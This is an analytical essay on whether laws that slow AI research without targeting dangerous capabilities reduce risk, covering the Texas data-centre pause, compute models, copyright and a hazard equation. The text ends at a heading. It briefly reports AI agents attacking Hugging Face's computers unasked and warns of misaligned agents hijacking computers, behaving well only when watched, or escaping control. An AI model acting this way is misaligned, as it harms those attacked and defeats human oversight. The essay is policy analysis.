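# Can regulation that slows AI research reduce risk if it does not target the most dangerous capabilities?

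## What does it mean for a law to slow AI research without targeting its dangers?

A law can slow research on artificial intelligence (AI) without referring to what any AI system can do. Suppose a state government, concerned about electricity prices, water or noise, stops approving new data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems would have to build elsewhere, pay more, or make do with the chips they already have. This would probably delay some of their research.

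The halt's effect on safety is much less clear. Many researchers, and now the heads of several of these companies, worry that particular AI abilities could cause a catastrophe. A system might help a small group make a biological weapon, or it might take over so much of AI research that people could no longer supervise the work. A halt on data-centre approvals delays chips for such systems, but also for systems that summarise meetings and for people trying to make AI safe. Existing data centres keep running, so a company determined to train a dangerous system this year could use chips from its other work.

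Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and a dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or enable mass harm. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. If the data-centre halt works, it produces a general slowdown, which is a delay to AI progress as a whole, regardless of which capabilities are dangerous. A targeted rule, such as a compulsory test for bioweapons knowledge, applies to a model because the model has or may have a dangerous capability. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and it includes testing, alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it).

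### Three effects and two senses of "effective"

A law can delay progress, stop a particular dangerous system, and protect or damage safety research. It can easily have one of these effects without the others. A ban on releasing any model that fails a bioweapons test stops that model but barely slows the rest of the field. The data-centre halt delays everybody without targeting any dangerous system.

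A law that slows AI research may or may not slow safety research. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose predicts that a pause would require safety researchers to get government approval, since their work can also make models more capable. She expects the approvals to slow them much as drug regulation slows medicine. A legislature could instead exempt safety work from the law's limits.

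"Effective" can mean that a law slows research or that it lowers risk, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a law delays every model by a year and nobody uses the year for anything, the same models arrive later with roughly the same risk. A good test might lower the risk with hardly any delay. An untargeted law, though, can lower risk mainly through the delay and what people do during it, so it can do little to lower risk if it fails to slow frontier research.

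### Which laws reach the frontier

Most laws that people describe as "slowing AI" differ in whether they apply to frontier research and whether they single out dangerous capabilities.

| Type of law | What it applies to | Binds frontier research? | Singles out dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre limits | New sites and power connections | Yes, if companies cannot build elsewhere | No |
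| Training-data limits | Text, images and other training material | In part, through higher costs or less data | No |
| Duties on hiring or credit systems | AI in decisions about individuals | Hardly | No |
| Compute limits | Models or companies above a set amount of compute | Yes | Only roughly, by size |
| Capability tests | Models that have, or may have, a dangerous capability | Yes, for models that fail | Yes |

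Duties on AI systems used in hiring and credit address real harms, such as unfair rejections, but they fall mostly on employers, banks and the firms that sell to them. A company could comply with all of these duties while training a model that could design a pathogen.

Compute limits are hard to classify in the last column. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, for example any that took more compute to train than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and would leave smaller ones alone or regulate them more lightly. Such a ban uses size as a proxy for danger. Belrose expected companies to get around it by building models that had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used them more efficiently.

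Some newer proposals set thresholds by measured ability instead of size, but still name no particular danger. OpenAI favours thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI treats perplexity as its nearest approximation to a model's IQ. Such a threshold would tightly constrain frontier research, but it would target dangerous abilities only if they rise with general ability. That may well be true, but a perplexity score alone cannot establish it.

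### From slowing AI to pacing it

Alexander set out the case for broad rules in his August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", also released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022). He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmental activists went to the same parties. He thought AI was already like that, because two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies doing capability research. Someone who believed that AI could end the world, and that nobody yet knew how to align it, might conclude that safety researchers should treat those companies as activists treat oil firms, and press for regulation.

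Such a person could want regulation because they trust the government to regulate wisely, or because they expect it at least to write rules burdensome enough to hobble the industry. The second reason is the plainest argument for untargeted law, because it does not require the rules to be any good. Alexander's examples were the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, both of which, he wrote, had in effect stopped their industries. These examples illustrate that regulation can slow an industry, but they do not establish whether anyone was safer as a result.

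He also gave reasons against such a campaign, which Katja Grace (2022) summarised that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, so less careful people elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. Worldwide coordination looked very difficult. The campaign would also sour relations with capability researchers, whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously inside the companies.

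Grace used "slowing down" for three things: a fall in the general speed of progress, such as a drop in funding would cause; a shift of people and money from riskier work to safer work; and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Only the first is a general slowdown as defined above. She had no strong view on whether anyone should do any of these. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing down without much thought, when the natural first guess about whether to do it was "probably".

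She saw a double standard in people who were willing to try designing a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, but considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build an unsafe one. She also denied that technology follows a fixed path that nobody can hold back. Societies had slowed or shelved many valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and some early work on recombinant DNA. Small obstacles could delay a technology even when nobody objected to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

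Grace's most useful point for judging broad laws is that people reason as if a regulation that misses some dangerous projects were worthless, and as if a temporary delay were no delay at all. Real policies have finite effects, so we have to estimate them. This seems right, and it means we cannot dismiss an untargeted law just because it is incomplete or temporary. It does not show that the law's effect is large, or even that the law reduces risk rather than increasing it. Grace's own examples include the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which ran from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban succeeded in slowing research, and quite possibly led to deaths. She describes the caution in cases like these as "probably-excessive", and claims only that such restraint is common.

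In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause. One objection was that companies needed longer than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause would not slow them. Another was that slowing research this way would not lower the risk, because research would resume afterwards with rivals closer behind and with an overhang, a stock of unused chips that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities.

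The participants defended a wide range of positions. Some wanted to save the delay until just before dangerous AI, when safety researchers would have the best models to study, and to make it no longer than the lead over the nearest rival. David Manheim preferred to pause until a regulator was in place that could examine frontier models for signs of danger. Others wanted a total stop, and Belrose wanted no pause. Manheim thought afterward that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, since those who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing.

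The vocabulary shifted to "pacing" in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. A passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026) describes needing "the option to buy time". So the signatories wanted the ability to slow development, but didn't say when it should be used. AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability come into existence, which is narrower than slowing AI in general.

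Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to use the extra time to study the faults that mattered. He compared the attempt to learning human psychology from bacteria. Two things had since changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used it to work on alignment. He did not want to halt training. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

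The replies came within hours. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also endorsed it and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call to slow down was a bid to capture their regulators.

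On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined legislation for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he wants the legislation to use capability thresholds rather than caps on compute. On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. It combines a commitment to keep building smarter AI with limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

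Neither essay satisfied those who wanted more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei to distinguish between a pause being infeasible and its being undesirable, and to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. The request is fair, because someone who thinks a pause is only infeasible, not undesirable, should welcome anything that makes it more feasible.

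### Allies with other aims

By the end of 2026, the company heads who favoured going slower mostly wanted rules tied to capability. People with no opinion about catastrophe can also push for broader limits. Berkowitz notes that data centres are unpopular. Residents near a planned site may want lower power bills. Writers and artists may want payment for the use of their work as training data, or a right to refuse it. Workers may want to keep their jobs, or at least have more time to find new ones. Each group has reason to support a law that makes AI slower or more expensive to build.

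Some people who fear catastrophe welcome allies who oppose AI for other reasons. Holly Elmore argued in the 2023 debate that safety campaigners had spent too much effort on companies and regulators and too little on the public. According to Alexander's summary of her view, the public in most Western countries dislikes AI and wants to stop it. A coalition open to everyone with a grievance against AI is far larger than one whose members must accept a theory of superintelligence.

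Alexander also argues that regulators tend to be too cautious, usually preventing the bad thing and a lot of good things with it. His main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under which, he says, the United States built no new plants from 1975 until 2023 and had no major accident. In fact, plants already under construction went on opening for years, and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Still, if regulators do lean towards too much caution, someone who fears extinction may accept losing those good things, and may not mind much if the law grew out of complaints about copyright.

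Others who share the fear do not want these allies. Those who want to save the delay for the last months before dangerous AI think an early, general slowdown would waste a lead that they can use only once. Matthew Barnett warned in the same debate that nobody may be able to control how long a pause lasts, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. An ally who wants no AI at all would not mind a permanent pause, but the prospect troubles Alexander. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thinks a world that never gets AI is more likely than not to face ruin or steep decline within a century. He would accept short, carefully designed pauses. Quintin Pope mainly feared that AI would concentrate power, so he would have backed rules that helped small companies catch up and opposed rules that left AI to a few supposedly safer ones.

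Safety campaigners' allies may settle for concessions that do not slow AI research. Copyright holders may be content with licence fees, which a rich company can pay and still train its model on schedule. Residents may be content if the data centre goes to the next state. Manheim was surprised to meet a sizeable group that wanted to go back to before GPT-4 for the sake of safety, so he had evidently associated the wish to undo recent AI progress with jobs and copyright. That group would still want to slow research after the fees were paid. Whether other allies would depends on their grievance. Safety campaigners who join a fight over hiring software, for example, may win it without delaying any frontier model.

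## Do broad laws slow frontier AI research at all?

A law can slow frontier research only by making companies short of something they need and cannot easily replace. Data-centre limits restrict compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. Copyright law restricts training material, compliance duties take up staff time, and bans on particular uses reduce the number of paying customers. Compute is probably the scarcest of these four resources, and a rich company can buy or do without most of the others.

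### Compute and power: the Texas pause

In Texas, the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators on 3 August 2026 to connect no new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited the applicants' finances, ownership, power use, water use and noise, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the grid, postponed the study that would have allocated power to the first batch of projects. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, with no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State Agency* (2026).

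Applicants had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand, but many of their projects were speculative. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study. Many of the projects delayed by the halt would probably never have been built anyway.

About 300 large data centres faced possible delays from the halt (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026), but the order did not cover many other projects. Part of the delay might have happened anyway, because ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026).

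Companies with their own power kept building during the pause. Chevron is building a plant to supply Microsoft without using the grid (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene by 10 September, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. Environmental groups found that the permitting agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of Abbott's September letter. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the agency said that it then suspended the permits that had slipped through and made applicants file on paper.

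Permits resumed on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit results were due. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first went to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for a $24 billion data centre. But as of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. The state's utility commission was due to discuss the audit on 17 December. If the commission lifts it that day, the pause will have lasted four and a half months. It could last much longer, because Abbott lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules.

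The pause mostly affected capacity still being planned, so any effect on frontier models would come in 2027 or later. A company can also build its next site in another state unless other states also pause permits, as some are trying to do. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. New York legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to stop new data-centre permits for at least three years, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving to another state, but they could still build in other countries at a higher cost.

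### How much slower is research with less compute?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a formula for the speed of capability research:

speed = φ(F) × (xK)^½

F is the capability of the company's best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of that capability. K is the company's total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Research compute is raised to the power of one half, so it has diminishing returns. Quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, and halving it cuts the speed by about 29 per cent.

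Gan applies the formula to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research.

Suppose a law halves the research share from the first day.

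1. A model of a given capability is equally productive with or without the law, so φ(F) affects both paths in the same way. Both need the same total research effort, where effort in each month is the square root of research compute.
2. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months. Over 18 months it grows by a factor of √8, or 2.83. The total effort needed is therefore proportional to 2.83 − 1 = 1.83.
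3. With half the research compute, each month yields √½, or 0.71, of the usual effort. To make up for this, the growth term has to reach 1.83 ÷ 0.71 = 2.59, which means that the square root of compute has to grow by a factor of 3.59.
4. At one doubling every 12 months, that takes 12 × log₂(3.59), or about 22 months.

So losing half of its research compute delays the company by about four months. This calculation assumes a growth rate and a power of one half, both of which Gan calls illustrative. But whatever the power, the delay can be at most six months if compute doubles every six months, because a company with half as much compute is only six months behind in hardware.

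The same arithmetic covers restrictions that look more like a data-centre law.

| Restriction, from the first month | Months to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Research compute halved | 22.1 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 22.5 |
| No new compute for 6 months, then normal growth from there | 21.7 |
| No new compute for 6 months, then the whole backlog at once | 18.4 |
| No new compute at all | 31.7 |

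The two six-month freezes differ only in what happens afterwards. If chip makers keep producing and companies install the whole backlog on the day the freeze ends, six months without new chips sets a company back less than two weeks. The company loses little because compute early in the period is small compared with what comes later. A law that delays construction while chips accumulate in warehouses could easily have this effect.

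Companies can also move compute between uses. In Gan's scenario, a company could lose 45 per cent of its total compute without reducing either kind of research if it cut off its customers. No company would want to do that for long, since customers pay for the next data centre. But a company that believed it was close to a decisive advance might sharply reduce customers' share of compute for a few months.

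*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects much longer delays. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs for it, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, ideas get harder to find, so companies need ever more compute for experiments to keep improving their algorithms at the same rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and if compute grows half as fast, any given milestone takes twice as long to reach.

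They then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80 per cent reliability is seven years. As a check, which they do not consider decisive, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger versions use the same algorithms as the smaller ones. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families (one shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation), though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

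The two models give different results for a company that has plenty of chips but gets no more. In Gan's model, the company still finishes, in 32 months. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress slows towards a standstill. Their model assumes that compute, not researchers, limits progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", where AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating on existing chips. That assumption is most doubtful once AI takes over most of the engineering, which is when Gan's scenario starts. I would therefore trust the longer delays more for a compute law passed well before AI automates its own research than for one passed during it.

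### Can researchers find better algorithms without more chips?

Companies also make progress by using the same chips more efficiently. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If researchers can sustain that rate with few chips, laws that restrict compute will become less effective.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many past innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. It covers 36 techniques used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the number of calculations behind the experiments and the capacity of the hardware. About half the techniques would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and a cap of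 eight H100s, a common AI chip, gave much the same result. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no calculation because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, although testing them could take a lot of hardware.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to dangerous AI development, so the finding does not help his employer's case. But his evidence has large gaps. The papers he studied report the experiments that worked, and leave out failures and much of the later testing at scale. He had no access to the secret techniques of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and he left out everything after the first stage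 of training. These gaps probably make innovation appear to need less compute than it does. However, researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully than researchers who had plenty, so they might need less compute than the papers suggest.

Computing requirements also grew about 2.5-fold a year among techniques that needed substantial computation. If that growth continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap that stopped few innovations in the past might stop many more.

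Later in 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gave a stronger reason to think that compute matters. It tested how much compute individual innovations save and whether the saving depends on model size. Most of the innovations tested gave small savings at any size. Together these came to less than a tenfold improvement, or roughly 10 per cent of the total at 2023 levels of compute. The rest came mainly from the switch to transformers from an older design and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale.

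These findings are compatible, because eight chips were enough to invent the transformer but getting most of its benefit required vastly more. A compute limit may therefore let researchers keep having good ideas while preventing companies from exploiting those ideas until the limit ends.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero if two inputs are useless without each other and rises as one can more easily replace the other. When they counted total research compute, they got 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace compute quite easily. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models, they got −0.10, or about zero, which suggests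 that more or better researchers would achieve little without more large experiments. The data don't show which way of counting is right, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on the final training of models and 90 per cent on experiments. A law that limits only the largest training runs would therefore miss most research compute, while limits on data centres or chips would affect both experiments and final training.

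The broadest such law would stop the production of AI chips everywhere. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider this feasible because a few dozen advanced factories make the chips and rivals could easily check whether those factories had closed. They suggest it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on existing chips or on research into algorithms, but they give no calculation. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, ten years of progress on existing chips would be equivalent to having about 59,000 times as much compute. A delay of decades therefore requires algorithmic progress to slow enormously once the supply of chips stops growing. The work on scale suggests this is possible, but Barnett's catalogue gives little reason to count on it.

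### Training data and copyright

Copyright law could slow research if courts or legislators made companies get permission before training on books, articles and pictures. American courts have mostly not required this so far. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It announced the same month that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but did not require any changes to its models.

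The law could still become stricter. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because he thought the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The effect of a lawsuit depends more on the size of the company than on the legal principle. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a rival search tool. It closed in 2021 because of the cost of the resulting lawsuit, four years before a judge rejected its main defence. Anthropic could afford to settle a much larger claim, though the settlement may have slowed it very slightly by using money that might otherwise have bought chips.

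It is also unclear whether frontier research is short of copyrighted data. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but also cite work finding that most algorithmic progress lets companies get more out of the data they have. Companies can buy licences, scan books they have bought (which Alsup allowed), or have their models write new training material. They can also train models in other countries. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train models based partly on how clear and easy to follow the rules are.

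An order to destroy a finished model would be much more serious, because the company would have to train it again without the disputed works, which could take months. A rule requiring permission from every copyright owner might delay it longer, since the company would have to find and negotiate with millions of people. A compulsory licence at a fixed price would avoid most of that delay, and rich companies would probably lobby for one.

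### Compliance work

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest general requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records, write technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The EU has since postponed these duties. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500. Critics thought these estimates far too low, but even a hundred times as much would be trivial for a company that spends billions on chips.

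The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it in its own laboratory without meeting the high-risk duties. (Separate duties do apply to the most capable general-purpose models, but those are closer to targeted rules.)

General digital regulation can reduce the number of new products. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, the paper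 estimated that app use and the benefit to consumers both fell by about a third in the long run.

This effect is large, but there are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to frontier AI. A typical app developer is small and earns little, so a few thousand euros in legal fees can make an app not worth keeping. The few frontier companies are rich and can spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of millions of users. Privacy law even seems to have helped some big firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European users soon after the GDPR took effect. The supplier market became more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its rivals. Similar burdens on AI might drive out many small companies without slowing frontier research much.

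Some legal scholars deny that good regulation slows innovation much. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed companies up. He cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and restrictive immigration and labour laws. He also cites IBM's report that common standards for tracing data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 per cent. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

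These examples are weaker than they sound. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and a firm that completes a regulator's tests was probably a better investment to begin with. Bradford's point is stronger, but it shows that other things matter more than digital regulation, and she accepts that compliance is costly, especially for smaller firms. Abiri himself describes a rule that caused delay. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months during a compulsory security assessment. Later Chinese models mostly passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. Even during the six-month delay, Baidu's researchers could keep working.

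If Abiri is right, people who support regulation because they expect it to hold the industry back will be disappointed, but targeted rules could reduce risk without slowing progress much.

### Limits on particular uses

A government can also ban certain uses of AI. The EU, for example, bans systems that score people's general social behaviour and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Such bans restrict what companies may sell, and slow research only by reducing revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe how more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips for training and experiments. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the one in which AI directly improves AI research. Losing one modest market would hardly affect the revenue loop.

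Even a ban on a whole product may do little if it is short and local. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding privacy notices and an age check. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used hourly records for more than 8,000 programmers to compare output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose.

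A long ban on a major product in a large market would matter more, especially if it covered the coding assistants that bring in much of the companies' revenue. But a law about what companies may sell would usually leave them free to use these assistants in their own AI research, which may be the most important use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, since the launch of coding agents, each one-point rise on an index of AI capability has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent.

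## How could extra time by itself lower the risk?

Delaying frontier models by a year lowers the risk only if people use the year to prepare. The main hope is safety research, because researchers who keep working during the delay will know more by the time anyone builds the dangerous models.

For example, suppose a team needs until spring 2028 to finish a test for whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. If, in autumn 2027, a company trains the first model that could escape human control, the test will come too late. If legislators have restricted power connections and the shortage delays that model by a year, the test will be ready, and the company can use it on that model and every later one. The legislators didn't need to know about the test or which model was dangerous.

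A law that slows AI research can reduce risk without distinguishing dangerous systems from harmless ones, because it delays all later models, and safety knowledge gained during the delay protects all of them.

People outside the AI companies can use the time too. Software firms can fix weaknesses that AI agents might exploit, and governments can prepare for attacks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Altman raised the possibility of pacing AI development to give society time to "harden" around each new level of capability.

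### The hazard equation

The same working paper by Gan that has a formula for the speed of research also has one for danger. The danger in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the formula doesn't cover people using AI to make biological weapons. Hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

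Gan writes this as λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S), where F is again capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising.

State hazard, h(F), comes from having a model of a given capability in use. Each month of use adds another chance that the model does something disastrous, so this part of the danger builds up with time. Amodei has warned of a danger that would partly fit this category. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could be powerful enough to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

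Step hazard, k(F), comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with progress. If a company advances twice as fast, it faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, and the total is the same. A pause therefore only postpones step hazard until the company resumes.

S is the stock of safety knowledge. When S is zero, e^(−S) is one, so safety knowledge does not reduce the hazard. Each time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves. Because e^(−S) multiplies everything in the brackets, safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion.

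The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

### When is another month worth it?

Imagine that a company pauses for one month and then carries on exactly as it would have done, only a month later.

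1. During the month, the current model stays in use. It contributes its state hazard, after allowing for existing safety knowledge. Call this w.
2. No step hazard arises during the month, because the company isn't advancing.
3. Safety researchers add an amount m to the stock of knowledge. For small m, this cuts every later hazard by about a fraction m.
4. If A is the total hazard still ahead, the extra knowledge saves about m × A.

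The month therefore lowers total hazard when

m × A > w

or, in words, when the knowledge gained per month times the hazard still ahead exceeds the current model's hazard per month.

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan sets m at 0.086, so a month of safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. With these assumptions, the test gives the following values at different points in the scenario.

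| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by the extra knowledge (m × A) | Added by waiting (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

Waiting lowers the risk a lot at first because the early models are fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. In this scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Waiting another month no longer lowers the overall risk after about month 16, when the model in use is itself very dangerous.

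The first month would be worthwhile even if safety research achieved very little. The smallest m that passes the test is w/A, or 0.0017, which is about one-fiftieth of Gan's figure. This break-even point doesn't depend on the 75 per cent, because if every hazard in the scenario were a tenth as large, both sides of the test would shrink by the same factor. It is low because the scenario's early models are much safer than its later ones. Someone who thinks today's models could already cause a catastrophe should want much stronger evidence that the extra time is productive.

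The pause doesn't have to move any chips to safety research either. Gan assumes that half of the growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, because companies also learn by studying the models their customers use. If a company gave all of its compute to customers during the first month, m would fall by half, but the month would still save about 0.057. Gan chose the one-half share and the other details of how researchers learn for illustration.

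### What would a year's pause do?

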